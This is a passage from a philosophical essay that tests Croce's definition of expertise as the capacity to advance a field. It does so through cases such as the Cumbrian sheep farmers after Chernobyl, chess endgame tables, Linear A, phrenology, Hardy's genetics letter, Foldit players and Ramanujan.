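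Croce's definition implies that Collins was never an expert in gravitational-wave physics, because he could not advance it. Many readers will find this easier to accept than the same verdict on the pathologist. Collins describes how much he depended on the physicists. One of the eight questions asked what kinds of noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Collins thought mainly of wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors, and he concluded that the physicists had got the answer wrong. His account had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that ripples in the ground matter far more. He had missed the change because he now went to only about one meeting a year. A pathologist also has to keep up with her field, but she can examine slides herself.

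Still, the case separates the ability to judge a field's claims from the ability to produce new ones. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, argue that science relies on interactional expertise in peer review, review committees and interdisciplinary projects. A referee often assesses an experiment she could not have carried out, and journals would be unwise to ignore her for that reason.

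Judging a field also involves knowing whom to take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, whose earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had started a long controversy, published a paper linking the waves to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists about it and found that only he had read it. The paper looked respectable to an outsider, but the community no longer found Weber credible. By 2015 Collins had lost much of this knowledge. When he went through emails he had saved from the two days after physicists saw the signal that became their first detection, he roughly knew only 20 of the 45 people who had written them. He thought he could fill his technical gaps with a few phone calls, but getting to know the people would take years. An editor who has not done an experiment for decades may know a field's people very well.

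### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

Collins learned to talk like a scientist. The sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, could not, but they had knowledge that the scientists needed.

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on British hills. On 13 May the agriculture ministry found lamb from the Cumbrian fells with 1,500 becquerels of radiocaesium per kilogram, 50% above the permitted level. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, the restrictions affected some 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep across the country, about a fifth of the national flock. The ban was meant to last three weeks, but the government did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

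The soil was part of the problem. Clay binds caesium, so grass growing on it soon takes up very little. But the acid, peaty soils of the fells leave caesium available to plants, so the sheep kept eating it. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review of a book that discusses the case, attributes the confused official advice to a false model of how caesium behaves in upland soils.

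The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). They could not have corrected the chemistry, but they knew how fell sheep graze, what the animals will eat and how much conditions vary even within one farm. Advisers suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers thought absurd. To test whether bentonite, a clay that binds caesium, reduced contamination, scientists spread it on fenced plots and grazed sheep there. The farmers warned that sheep used to the open fell would lose condition when fenced in, which would spoil the results. The scientists went ahead and later abandoned the trial for that reason, without acknowledging that the farmers had been right.

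Wynne studied why the farmers stopped trusting scientists, but the episode also bears on Croce's definition. Keeping sheep alive on a mountain is practical expertise, so Croce might want to exclude the farmers along with the pianists. But their warning was a true judgement about what would happen to penned sheep, and heeding it would have improved a scientific experiment. By Croce's standard, they arguably had the capacity to contribute to progress, at least in the study of contaminated sheep, even though nobody listened to them.

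Collins and colleagues doubt that listening would have been enough. They argue that even if British society had held sheep farmers in high regard, farmers and scientists would still have lacked a common language. They would have the scientists learn the farmers' language by sending one or two people to spend time with them and bring back what they learned. This seems fair, since farmers cannot be expected to master radiochemistry before reporting on the health of their sheep. But a farmer's contribution might then reach science only through a scientist, who might get the credit.

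### Three ways to save the definition

The example of the farmers suggests one defence of Croce, that practitioners advance knowledge informally. His definition does not mention journals. A nurse who notices that a drug makes certain patients dizzy may change what her whole ward knows, and an engineer at an AI company whose findings stay inside the company may do the same for colleagues. This defence answers critics who treat every unpublished expert as a counterexample, but it does not cover people who apply existing knowledge superbly and add nothing to it, such as the pathologist who would miss the new disease.

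Croce could include a doctor who never publishes by letting "progress" cover each correct diagnosis, but then he would have trouble excluding others. Emma, the girl who has read one medical textbook, might correctly diagnose her cousin's rash as measles before anyone else had. That would now count as a contribution to medicine, so requiring the capacity to advance the field would no longer exclude her.

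Another defence is to reserve "expert" for researchers and call everyone else an epistemic authority. Croce leans this way in his conclusion, where he matches experts with researchers and authorities with teachers. He adds that great researchers who teach badly benefit society more by staying in research. Philosophers may use words in a technical sense, but if that lets Croce overrule intuition about the pathologist, it also lets Goldman overrule intuition about Shyler.

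The pathologist might not even qualify as an authority. On Croce's full account, one person is an authority for another only if she is both more reliable in the domain and uses what he calls novice-oriented abilities, such as intellectual generosity and sensitivity to what a novice needs, to answer the other's questions. Suppose the pathologist is always right but lacks these abilities, and only surgeons can understand her reports. A patient who asks her what his result means learns nothing. She is then neither an expert nor an authority for him, although his treatment depends on her judgement. Croce could drop the requirement for novice-oriented abilities, which would make her an authority for nearly everybody, but she would then be grouped with Loren, like the injured immunologist.

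A more natural view is that there are several kinds of expert. Croce has moved towards this view in his reply to Quast and in joint work on ethics. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce find no convincing reason to reduce moral expertise to a single model, whether an authority on moral questions or a person skilled in acting well. Likewise, a pathologist who studies how tumours spread and one who reads slides could count as two kinds of expert in pathology. This view gives the right answer in every case so far, but it abandons the "if and only if". Being able to advance a field would be one way of being an expert in it, which is all that Fileva grants.

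Someone who recognizes several kinds of expertise also has to explain what they have in common. Otherwise he can add a new kind whenever a critic produces a new example, until the word covers anyone who is good at anything. Collins and Evans face a similar difficulty, the "problem of extension", when they ask how far participation in technical decisions should reach beyond qualified scientists. Collins and colleagues tie expertise to groups with a language of their own, which an outsider would find hard to fake. By this test, parents have an expertise but people who wear shoelaces do not. Some will think the test too generous to parents, and it is little help in judging a solitary wine merchant who learned by tasting.

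A hospital would also have to decide which kind of expert it wanted, since a researcher with a brilliant theory about how tumours spread may be a poor choice to read routine pathology slides.

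## Experts in fields that have stalled or are finished

The injured immunologist lost the capacity to advance her field because an accident changed her. A person may also be unable to advance a field because of the state of the field. Its questions may all have been answered, as with chess endings. Nobody may be able to answer the questions that remain, as with an undeciphered script. Or what its researchers look for may not exist, as with phrenology.

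### Chess endings

Computers have worked out whether each chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly. Programmers in Moscow completed the seven-piece tables in 2012, and anyone with the tables can now look up the answer.

Grundmann counts chess players among the performative experts, but an analyst who had specialised in these chess endings for thirty years would not need to play. Her expertise would be cognitive, because she would make judgements that are true or false, such as that Black can hold the draw in a given position.

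A player specializes in certain endgames, and programmers then complete tables showing the result of every position in them. On Croce's definition, she is an expert only if she can contribute to progress on these endgames by giving true answers to disputed questions. Once the tables exist, nobody disputes who wins a given position, so she has nothing to contribute and is not an expert. The day before, some positions were still open and she might have solved one, so she was an expert then. The definition therefore implies that she lost her expertise overnight, even though she forgot nothing.

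Ross (2020), in *How intellectual communities progress*, gives a reason to reject a defender's possible reply that working out a chess ending by hand is still progress of a kind. He holds that progress consists in settling questions and belongs to a community, not to its individual members. A scientist who measured the boiling point of mercury again today would make no progress, because the scientific community already knows that it is about 356°C. In another of Ross's examples, a biologist publishes a paper on how far the male midge flies for food, and everyone who read it eventually dies or forgets it. The question remains settled because another biologist can look up the answer. For the same reason, it does not matter that nobody has memorised the chess tables.

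Ross adds that, on Croce's definition, a community that had answered every question in its subject would have no experts in that subject, which is a strange result of complete success.

A better defence is that research on chess endings is not finished. The tables show which moves win but not why, and some wins take hundreds of moves that no grandmaster can explain. Somebody could still discover a rule that helps people play them. This is true of real chess, but even if people had found all the useful rules, the analyst would be no worse at judging positions.

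It is also unusually easy to check whether somebody is an expert in a finished field. Bach, in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise* (2019), describes research showing that experts outperform novices in chess, weather forecasting and livestock judging, where they get clear feedback on their mistakes, but generally not in stockbroking or long-term political forecasting. The analyst could judge a thousand positions she had never seen and then use the tables to count her errors. If she got 980 right and a good club player got 600, that would be very strong evidence of her expertise.

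### Linear A

The Minoans of Crete wrote in Linear A, mostly on clay, from about 1800 to 1450 BC. Nobody has deciphered it. It shares many signs with Linear B, a later script for an early form of Greek, which Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952. Specialists can therefore guess the sounds of many Linear A words, but they do not know the language.

Suppose a scholar knows every surviving Linear A inscription. She can recognise a forgery, and when an amateur claims to have read the tablets, she can show him which signs he has confused. But neither she nor anybody else can answer the main question in her field, which is what the tablets mean. If expertise requires the ability to advance the field, and advancing it means answering that question, there are no experts on Linear A. Her failure to answer it is little evidence of a lack of ability, since nobody else has answered it either.

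Ventris was brilliant, but also lucky in his material. Linear B recorded a language that scholars already knew, and the tablets contained names of Cretan towns that he could guess. If the Minoan language has no known relative, even someone as able as Ventris might get nowhere with the surviving Linear A tablets. Under this definition, whether a living scholar is an expert would then depend on the history of a language that died out thousands of years ago.

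Croce's definition is not incoherent, since some capacities do depend on outside facts. A key can no longer open a door once someone changes the lock, although the key is the same as before. But a museum has the same reason to ask the Linear A scholar if a tablet is genuine, whether or not anyone will ever read the script.

Croce himself objects that Quast's account makes expertise "hostage" to which clients a person serves and what they need. He can consistently reject that dependence and accept that expertise depends on the state of research, because the state of research on Linear A is the same for every client. But the scholar and the chess analyst still have the competence that he hopes a definition will help people find.

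### Phrenology

Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall taught that the brain consists of separate organs for different traits, and that a large organ raises a bump on the skull. His followers called the theory phrenology and claimed to read people's characters from these bumps, which are in fact unrelated to character.

Phrenologists disputed which part of the skull showed a trait such as benevolence. No part does, so every answer they gave was wrong. By Croce's definition, they were not experts in reading character from skulls, which seems right in this case. Grundmann agrees that Gall was never an expert, because nobody can competently judge personality from the shape of a skull.

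The phrenologists did have a skill, which was applying the rules of phrenology. Two well-trained phrenologists could find the same bump on a stranger's head and look up the same trait on their chart. Bach imagines a similar case in which a quack trains pupils in the rules of snake-oil medicine. He can correct their mistakes at once, and they become very good at following the rules, but they heal nobody.

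Croce's definition excludes Gall, the analyst and the Linear A scholar for much the same reason, which is that none of them can answer the questions in dispute. It needs a way to count the analyst and the scholar as experts without also counting Gall.

### Would they contribute if they could?

Croce could reply that the analyst and the scholar *would* contribute if there were something to contribute, just as a chemist without a laboratory would if she had one. But it is hard to say which circumstances we may imagine to be different.

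In chess, we might imagine that the tables do not exist. But a young analyst will have learned much of what she knows from them, and if we also take away that knowledge, we no longer know how good she would be. If we let her keep it, she could settle thousands of disputed positions from memory, but so could anyone who had memorised the same entries. Denny, the ski instructor, could likewise settle thousands of questions if physiologists had lost their textbooks. We therefore have to ask how the analyst would do with positions she has never seen. We can test that with the tables in place, and this would show us how well she judges positions, not whether she can advance the field.

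For Linear A, we might imagine that archaeologists discover a long text in both Minoan and Egyptian. This would help every scholar of the script, but some would still be unable to decipher it, because scholars differ in ability. French soldiers found the Rosetta Stone, which has one text in Greek and two Egyptian scripts, in 1799, but Jean-François Champollion did not announce his decipherment of hieroglyphs until 1822. The imagined discovery can't be too informative, since a complete dictionary would let a first-year student read the tablets.

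To apply Croce's reply to Gall, we would have to imagine that skulls do reveal character. Gall might have done very well in such a world, since he was curious and hard-working and collected hundreds of skulls and casts. But if we may imagine anything, Croce's reply makes both Gall and most astrologers experts.

Croce can avoid this by allowing us to change what people know and what evidence they have, but not the subject they are studying. The analyst then qualifies because we can imagine removing the chess tables, and the scholar qualifies because we can imagine supplying a bilingual text. Gall does not qualify, because we would have to change how skulls are related to character. The restriction is not arbitrary, because when we imagine a laboratory for the chemist, we do not also imagine that chemistry is different.

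This is probably the best version of Croce's definition, but it weakens the original requirement that experts be able to advance their field. They now need an ability that would advance it in other circumstances, and in the analyst's case the only way to identify this ability is to see how well she judges.

### What counts as progress

The Linear A scholar may not need an imaginary discovery if "progress" includes more than answering the main question. Specialists generally agree, for example, that a word they transcribe as *ku-ro* means "total", because it appears at the end of lists, next to the sum of the entries above. That is a true answer to a small question, so it might count as a contribution even under Croce's clause.

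Ross counts much more as progress. In 1610 Galileo published telescopic evidence that the moon has mountains and craters, contrary to the accepted view that it was a perfect sphere. Many scholars rejected the evidence, so the community as a whole neither knew nor believed that he was right. But it would be odd to say that the community had made no progress. In Ross's view it had progressed in three ways, by taking up an important question, by acquiring evidence for the right answer and by becoming more confident in that answer. Each is enough for partial progress, even if the community never settles the question.

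An established answer can raise a good new question. In Ross's example, once scientists establish that Neanderthals controlled fire, they can ask whether Neanderthals made it themselves or only used natural fires. A Linear A scholar could similarly ask whether all the inscriptions are in one language, or publish a tablet that nobody has studied. She would be advancing her field even if nobody ever deciphers the script. Ross's account is closer than Croce's clause to what researchers do, and Croce could adopt it by dropping the clause. But Ross's account does not help the chess analyst, because nobody needs more evidence about a position in the tables.

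Ruling out an answer is less obviously progress. Ross is unsure whether a community makes progress when it simply drops a false belief, without new evidence and without reopening the question. But someone who refutes a reading of Linear A usually produces evidence against it, which is easier to count as progress.

Phrenology shows that whether a field has anything true to find depends partly on how we describe it. In the 1820s Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and found that the effects did not match Gall's map of the organs. If phrenology is the study of what skulls reveal about character, this was evidence that they reveal nothing, which is the correct answer, and Flourens was better able to advance the field than the phrenologists were. It is more natural to call him an expert on the brain, and Gall, who was a capable anatomist, may have been one too. Gall also asked a good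 question, whether different parts of the brain do different things, and later neurologists found that they do.

A strict demand for truth may also exclude scientists whom everyone regards as experts. In *Expertise and Cognition*, Watson points out that physicists now reject much of what Copernicus, Kepler and Newton believed. Copernicus thought, for instance, that the planets move in combinations of perfect circles. Watson argues that we can't solve the problem by saying Copernicus was an expert in his time but would not be one now, because the truths of physics have not changed. If an expert needs some minimum number of true beliefs, and Copernicus would fall short of it today, he also fell short in 1543.

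Watson criticises definitions like Goldman's, and Croce raises a related objection to Goldman, mentioning that before the 1950s most scientists believed that cigarettes contained no harmful chemicals. But Croce's own clause about true answers raises the problem again. Ptolemy gave the wrong answer to one great question, which Copernicus answered correctly by saying that the earth goes round the sun.

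The problem also affects Grundmann's contrast between Ptolemy, who was once an expert, and Gall, who never was. Under the best truth-based definition Grundmann can find, an expert must be more competent than most people at the time and must also meet a fixed standard of competence. Gall fails the fixed standard, but if Watson is right, Ptolemy seems to fail it too.

But Ptolemy fails only if we judge him by his beliefs about how the heavens are arranged. Astronomers could use his methods to predict eclipses and the positions of the planets, usually well enough to be useful. Nobody could reliably judge a stranger's character with Gall's method. If the fixed standard is a reliable ability to answer a good range of questions at least approximately, Ptolemy met it in the second century and would meet it now. He would not be an expert today, because so many people can do better. This answers Watson,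 although it means accepting answers that are only roughly true.

### Are philosophers experts?

Philosophers have argued for centuries about free will, the mind and the existence of God without reaching agreement, and they disagree about whether this shows that they lack expertise. Licon (2012), in *Sceptical Thoughts on Philosophical Expertise*, argues that it does. Experts on a subject are generally reliable about it, he says, and people who are reliable about the same questions should generally agree. Philosophers generally disagree about the main questions of philosophy, so he concludes that they are not experts on them. He grants that they are experts on what other philosophers have thought. A scholar may therefore be an expert on Hobbes's view of freedom without being an expert on whether anybody is free.

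Licon compares philosophers with calculators. If nineteen out of twenty calculators always agree, the nineteen are probably reliable and the other one is probably broken. But calculators with the same faulty chip would also agree, as phrenologists with the same chart did, so agreement is good evidence of reliability only when people reach it independently. Licon's argument requires only that lasting disagreement is evidence of unreliability, and he is right about that for a group. If 60 per cent of philosophers think free will is compatible with determinism and 40 per cent think it is not, at most 60 per cent of them are right.

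Some philosophers may still be reliable. Bach argues that some members of a community may be able to recognise a good theory even if the community as a whole cannot, just as some jazz musicians are expert flautists although most are not. He also claims that philosophers' theories are more accurate on average than novices' theories. This is true only if the less reliable philosophers are not much worse than novices. Suppose novices are right half the time, and a tenth of philosophers are right 90 per cent of the time. If the other philosophers do as well as novices, the average for all philosophers is 54 per cent. If the others are right only 45 per cent of the time, the average is 49.5 per cent, slightly below the novices' 50 per cent.

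Bach therefore needs a reason to think that training in philosophy improves people's theories, even though philosophers cannot check their answers as a chess player can. He suggests that they get feedback from the qualities of the theories themselves. He assumes, without defending it, that if two theories fit the evidence equally well, the one that is simpler and explains more is more likely to be true. Some philosophers think that such qualities make a theory convenient but no more likely to be true.

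A separate dispute concerns philosophers' intuitions, which are their immediate judgements about imaginary cases. In experiments, irrelevant factors such as the order of the cases have influenced professionals as well as students. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* concludes that appealing to expertise can still partly justify philosophers' use of intuitions.

Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), considers the threat that there may be no experts on disputed questions. If two people disagree and each thinks the other equally likely to be right, it seems irrational for either to keep her belief, so neither has knowledge. Lackey answers that an expert may not need this kind of knowledge. An expert may know the evidence and arguments about a question without knowing the answer, or may reliably tell people the truth without believing it, like a creationist who teaches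 evolution accurately.

The other threat is that when experts disagree, laypeople cannot tell which ones to believe. Lackey would solve this by treating experts as advisors, whose word is one piece of evidence among others, instead of as authorities to whom people defer. A patient's family may not know whether a hospital's ethics consultant has the right moral theory, but they can tell whether she explains the options clearly and listens to them.

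This is sensible advice about using experts, but it works less well for identifying them, because a phrenologist could also explain things clearly and listen well. Lackey says that someone who is wholly unreliable about both a field's main questions and the evidence and arguments about them is not an expert, but a well-read phrenologist could be reliable about what other phrenologists had argued. Grundmann deals with such people more simply, by treating knowledge of a field's literature as expertise in a different and very specific domain, so the phrenologist is an expert on the literature of phrenology but not on character.

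If progress requires true answers, we cannot tell whether Croce's definition makes philosophers experts on free will until we know which of them, if any, can find the right answer. They qualify more easily on Ross's account, because he thinks philosophers can make progress by asking better questions and finding evidence for correct theories, even if they never agree. He compares them to walkers on a foggy ridge, who may be going the right way without being able to tell. Croce's own work is an example. Even if his definition is false, the case of Denny may still be good evidence that an expert needs more than a large store of true beliefs.

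## People who advance a field by accident or from outside it

The injured immunologist and the pathologist who would miss a new disease both seem to be experts, although neither can advance her field. Croce's definition would also be false if somebody could advance a field without being an expert in it. Fileva rules this out because she accepts the ability to contribute as sufficient for expertise. Grundmann thinks that mathematicians advance fields in which they are not experts all the time. Some apparent outsiders contribute by accident, without ever having had the capacity to do so, so it matters how a contribution comes about.

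### The farmer's fossil

Suppose a farmer ploughs up a skull and takes it for a cow's. His daughter's teacher sends it to a museum, where palaeontologists use it to settle an old dispute about when a family of mammals reached Europe. The farmer has done more for palaeontology than some palaeontologists do in a career, but nobody would call him an expert on fossils.

The farmer who found the skull is not a counterexample, because Croce requires a capacity and the farmer was only lucky. In *We Should Redefine Scientific Expertise*, Uygun Tunç adopts the philosopher Ernest Sosa's account of competence. For Sosa, a competence is a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries, and a person deserves credit for a success when it comes from such a competence. Someone who guesses the combination of a safe opens it without having the ability to open safes. Similarly, if the museum hired the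 farmer to find a second skull, he would not know where to dig, so his find is weak evidence of any ability.

Reliable success is not enough either. Suppose the farm lies on a rich fossil bed, and the farmer ploughs up something important every spring. He contributes dependably, but if he sold the farm, the buyer would do just as well. Sosa says that a complete competence consists of a skill, being in proper shape to use it, and a suitable situation. A driver, for example, needs to know how to drive, to be awake and sober, and to have a passable road. Croce's "capacity" has to mean the skill, which a chemist has even without a laboratory and the farmer lacks despite his excellent situation.

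### Penzias and Wilson

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were preparing an antenna at Bell Laboratories to measure faint radio waves from the outskirts of our galaxy. It picked up noise they couldn't explain, equivalent to a temperature of about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero, in every direction and every season. They ruled out New York City as the source, taped over the antenna's joints and removed a pair of pigeons, but the noise remained. Then Penzias heard that Robert Dicke's group at nearby Princeton was building an instrument to look for radiation left over from a hot early universe. The noise turned out to be this radiation, and the two groups published side by side in 1965. Penzias and Wilson reported only the measurement and left its meaning for cosmology to Dicke's group. Penzias and Wilson shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1978.

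Luck explains less of this discovery than people often suggest. Penzias and Wilson were lucky in what the noise turned out to be, but they could measure it because they knew how much noise to expect from the antenna. They had compared it with a source cooled with liquid helium. Edward Ohm, an engineer at the same company, had used the same antenna in 1961, and his figures also left about three degrees unexplained. But the uncertainty in his estimates was about as large as the excess, so he could not conclude anything from it.

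Penzias and Wilson certainly had the capacity to advance radio astronomy, in which they were experts, and they used it again in 1970, when they and Keith Jefferts discovered carbon monoxide between the stars. Whether they could also advance cosmology in 1964 depends on what counts as a contribution. If an expert has to offer true answers to disputed questions, as Croce's clause requires, then Dicke's group made the contribution by giving the answer. If acquiring evidence is enough, as Ross holds, then Penzias and Wilson advanced cosmology themselves without knowing it.

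Croce can reasonably say that chance, not ability, connected Penzias and Wilson's work with cosmology. This reply fails from 1965 on, because they could then have deliberately measured the cosmic microwave background at other wavelengths. But by then they had also learned some cosmology, so they were no longer clearly outsiders.

### Hardy's letter about short fingers

Grundmann argues that mathematicians have helped biology, psychology and economics make enormous progress without being experts in any of them. He gives no names, but G. H. Hardy is a good example.

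In 1908 the geneticist Reginald Punnett asked Hardy about an objection to Mendel's theory of heredity. People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and a variant is dominant if one copy is enough to produce its trait. A condition that causes short fingers is dominant, so if two parents each have one copy of the variant, on average three in four of their children will have short fingers. The statistician Udny Yule had reportedly suggested that, if Mendel were right, such a trait should spread until three in four people in the whole population had it, but most people's fingers are of normal length.

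Hardy answered with a few lines of algebra. Let *p* be the share of all copies in the population that are the short-fingered variant, and *q* = 1 − *p* the share that are not. If people choose partners without regard to their fingers, a child has two copies of the variant with probability *p*², one copy with probability 2*pq*, and none with probability *q*². The variant's share among the children's copies is then *p*² plus half of 2*pq*, which is *p*(*p* + *q*), or simply *p*. Since the share has not changed, the proportions will be the same in the next generation too. If one copy in ten is the variant, 19 per cent of people have short fingers, and so will 19 per cent of their grandchildren. (This assumes a large population, and that short fingers do not affect how many children people have.)

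Hardy sent the argument to *Science* and apologized for intruding on "matters of which I have no expert knowledge". Geneticists now call the result the Hardy–Weinberg principle, after him and a German doctor who found it independently.

Unlike the farmer, who was lucky, Hardy succeeded because of his ability. If Punnett had asked about a gene with three variants, Hardy could have solved that too, whereas most people in his place could have solved neither problem. The word "capacity" therefore does not exclude him. He even satisfies Croce's narrow clause about true answers, since he settled a question that geneticists were disputing.

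Any progress Hardy made was in genetics, though a defender of the definition might say that he contributed only mathematics and that the genetics was Punnett's. The algebra was of no interest to mathematicians, and Hardy wrote that he would have expected biologists to know it already.

A better reply is that Hardy would never have noticed the problem without Punnett. Croce describes research-oriented abilities as abilities to "find and face new problems", and Hardy could only face them. However, many good researchers take their problems from colleagues or supervisors, and some mathematicians find biological problems for themselves. Alan Turing, for example, proposed in 1952 that two chemicals spreading through an embryo at different speeds could produce patterns such as spots.

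Croce could also narrow the domain and call Hardy an expert in the mathematics of heredity. He was one, but if we always redraw the domain to fit what an outsider can do, no outsider can ever be a counterexample. A plant breeder in 1908 would still have wanted to know that Hardy was the wrong person to ask about her peas.

### A million models of a protein

Outsiders who advance a field are not always experts in another academic subject, as mathematicians are. In 2011, players of an online game helped solve a biochemistry problem that specialists had failed to solve for more than a decade. Most of the players had little or no background in biochemistry.

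The Mason-Pfizer monkey virus causes a disease like AIDS in monkeys. It needs an enzyme called a protease to mature, and researchers had crystals of this enzyme but couldn't work out its structure. X-rays scattered by a crystal give only part of the information needed. Researchers can supply the rest by starting from a roughly correct model of the molecule, but no available model was close enough. In related viruses the protease consists of two identical halves, but this crystal contained single halves. Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues later found, in *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (2011), that the halves taken from other viruses differed from the true structure mainly in a flap, which folds over the body of the single molecule in an unusual way.

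Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues (2011), in *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game players*, describe giving the problem to players of Foldit. In this game, a player pulls and twists a protein on the screen, and the score rises as the protein's calculated energy falls. During the three-week contest, three players on a team called the Contenders built on each other's work. A player with the username spvincent greatly improved one of the starting models, grabhorn then corrected the core of the protein, and mimi tucked in a loop that had been sticking out. Within hours, standard software showed that the solution based on mimi's model was almost certainly correct, and the scientists finished the structure a few days later.

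Gilski and colleagues report that the players generated over a million models, so the winner may have succeeded by luck. If each model had an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, a million models would include at least one success about 63 per cent of the time. The players as a group would then be fairly likely to succeed, but the individual winner would be as lucky as the farmer.

But three players produced the winning model by building on each other's work, and the models' accuracy rose in several jumps as the game went on. Foldit players had also done well in an earlier international contest to predict protein structures. A computer program had produced five models of one protein and ranked the best of them fourth. A team called the Void Crushers chose that model anyway and improved it until it was the best that any group submitted for that protein.

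The players' ability was narrow. Khatib and colleagues report that when the structures of related proteins were known, the players did worse than the best methods. The players also got stuck whenever a starting model already had a low energy, because almost any change made the score worse. The scientists knew this by the time of the protease contest, so they chose starting models that scored badly.

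A player could do all this without knowing what a protease is for. The players produced a model of a real molecule, which is accurate or inaccurate, and it answered a question that structural biologists had been asking for years. This counts against excluding them under Croce's limit to cognitive expertise, though one might argue that folding a protein on a screen is a performance. If a capacity to contribute is sufficient for cognitive expertise, it is hard to see why a skilled player is not an expert in structural biology.

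### Requiring understanding

Croce could naturally reply that experts must also understand their field. Hardy knew one of Mendel's rules but could not have said which traits follow it or why a breeding experiment had gone wrong. A Foldit player may know even less about viruses.

Croce's official condition for expertise is understanding a field better than most people do. In 1908 most people had never heard of Mendel, so after one conversation with Punnett, Hardy probably understood heredity better than they did. To exclude him, Croce needs a stricter condition. He uses one when he argues that only people with "great understanding" of a discipline can grasp its problems well enough to advance it. If experts need great understanding, then Hardy, the Foldit players, and Penzias and Wilson in 1964 were not experts in the fields they advanced.

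Croce presents understanding as a requirement of the capacity to advance a field, not as a separate condition for expertise. But Hardy and the better Foldit players seem to show that people can have the capacity without the understanding, at least when somebody else brings them the problem. Croce therefore cannot use the requirement to show that they lacked the capacity, because their cases are evidence against it. To exclude them, he would have to amend the definition so that an expert is someone who has both great understanding of a field and the capacity to advance it.

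The amended definition classifies the outsiders correctly, but the capacity to advance the field no longer seems to contribute much to it. When someone has only that capacity or only an understanding of the field, we judge their expertise by their understanding. Hardy could advance genetics without understanding it well, and he was not an expert. The injured immunologist understands immunology but can't advance it, and she seems to be an expert. The same is true of the pathologist and of the lecturer who checks her colleagues' proofs.

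A defender of the definition could look for someone who understands a field but cannot advance it, and who is clearly not an expert. Fileva describes a layperson who gains true beliefs and understanding by carefully reading many books on a subject, but is still not an expert. This suggests that understanding alone is not enough for expertise. But in Fileva's view, the reader needs the ability to judge the subject without relying entirely on another expert's word, rather than the capacity to advance the field. The pathologist judges every slide this way.

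### Did Ramanujan understand mathematics?

A lack of understanding can disqualify these people as experts only if experts need understanding, which Grundmann denies. He prefers to define an expert at a given time as someone who has more evidence about the domain than the majority, reasons from it more reliably, and is sufficiently competent as a result. This definition also excludes Hardy as an expert in genetics, because he had little evidence about it. Ramanujan is again the counterexample to requiring understanding. He was reliable enough for laypeople to defer to but could not give the proofs that Grundmann thinks understanding requires.

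Ramanujan's notebooks are poor evidence of what he could have explained to somebody else, because he wrote them for his own use. They contain over three thousand results, almost all without proofs, but Bruce Berndt, who spent decades editing the notebooks and proving their results, thinks Ramanujan could prove most of them. Paper was expensive, so Ramanujan worked on a slate and copied out only the results. He also seems to have adopted the style of G. S. Carr's *Synopsis*, from which he learned much of his mathematics and which lists thousands of theorems with very little proof.

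Ramanujan's published papers do contain proofs. A partition of a number is a way of writing it as a sum of whole numbers. For example, 4 has five partitions (4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1). Ramanujan noticed in a table that 4, 9 and 14 have 5, 30 and 135 partitions, all multiples of five, and that the pattern held for every fifth number after that in the table. In 1919 he published a proof that it continues forever.

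Some evidence supports Grundmann. Hardy thought that Ramanujan had arrived in England with only a vague idea of what a proof was. He wrote that Ramanujan found his results by a mixture of argument, intuition and generalising from examples, and could not explain coherently how he had reached them. Since Hardy worked with him for years, this deserves more weight than guesses about what Ramanujan worked out on his slate. But Hardy's account describes someone who argued badly by Cambridge standards, not someone who had no idea why his results were true. Leonhard Euler handled infinite series in the eighteenth century in ways that fall short of modern standards of rigour, yet he understood them better than almost anyone.

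Ramanujan was also less reliable in some areas than in others. In his first letters to Hardy, he made false claims about prime numbers. Hardy traced these mistakes to Ramanujan's ignorance of the theory of functions of a complex variable, which the subject requires. If Ramanujan had received correct answers without understanding them, we would not expect his errors to occur where he lacked knowledge.

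Fileva also mentions Ramanujan, but as a probable example of a self-taught person who understands a field as well as trained researchers do, which fits the history better. Grundmann could replace him with an imaginary woman who finds correct theorems in her head each morning without knowing where they come from. Mathematicians would have good reason to record what she said. But it is doubtful that she would be an expert, and Grundmann's own definition would exclude her because she does not reason from evidence.

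### Who has the capacity in a team?

Hardy's proof was short enough for one person to write on a postcard, but finding the protease's structure took many people, none of whom could have done it alone. Biochemists in Prague made the protein, crystallographers in Poznań grew the crystals and collected the X-ray data, and a group in Seattle ran the game and screened the players' models.

Croce requires only that an expert be able to *contribute* to an advance, as a member of a team does. This is more realistic than requiring the ability to make an advance alone, which very few modern scientists have. But it makes the problem of outsiders worse, because the Foldit players contributed, and so does the technician who keeps the X-ray source running.

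In *For a Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, Croce also applies his account to groups. A group is a collective expert in a domain if and only if it has more true beliefs about the domain than most agents have and possesses research-oriented abilities. He thinks a group can know something that no member knows. In his example, several engineers test a new material for drones. Each does one part of the test and enters the results into a computer, which combines them and reliably predicts that the material is resilient enough. The team knows this, he says, before any single engineer does. A team whose members are stubborn at home can also be open-minded, if they jointly commit to being open-minded at work and reliably manage it.

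It is not clear that the people who solved the protease's structure were a group in this sense. The Contenders worked together, but they were competing for points against other teams, and they had hardly made a joint commitment with the biochemists in Prague. Croce also leaves understanding out of the conditions for groups, because he thinks extending it to them is too complicated. This omission is serious if understanding separates experts from able outsiders.

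Uygun Tunç would identify an expert by starting with a research question, asking what competence is needed to answer it, and only then asking who or what has that competence. The expert may be one person, a person with an instrument, or a whole collaboration. She cites the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, who observed particle physicists at the CERN laboratory near Geneva and concluded that no individual or small group could have produced their results. Uygun Tunç holds that the collaboration is the expert for questions like theirs.

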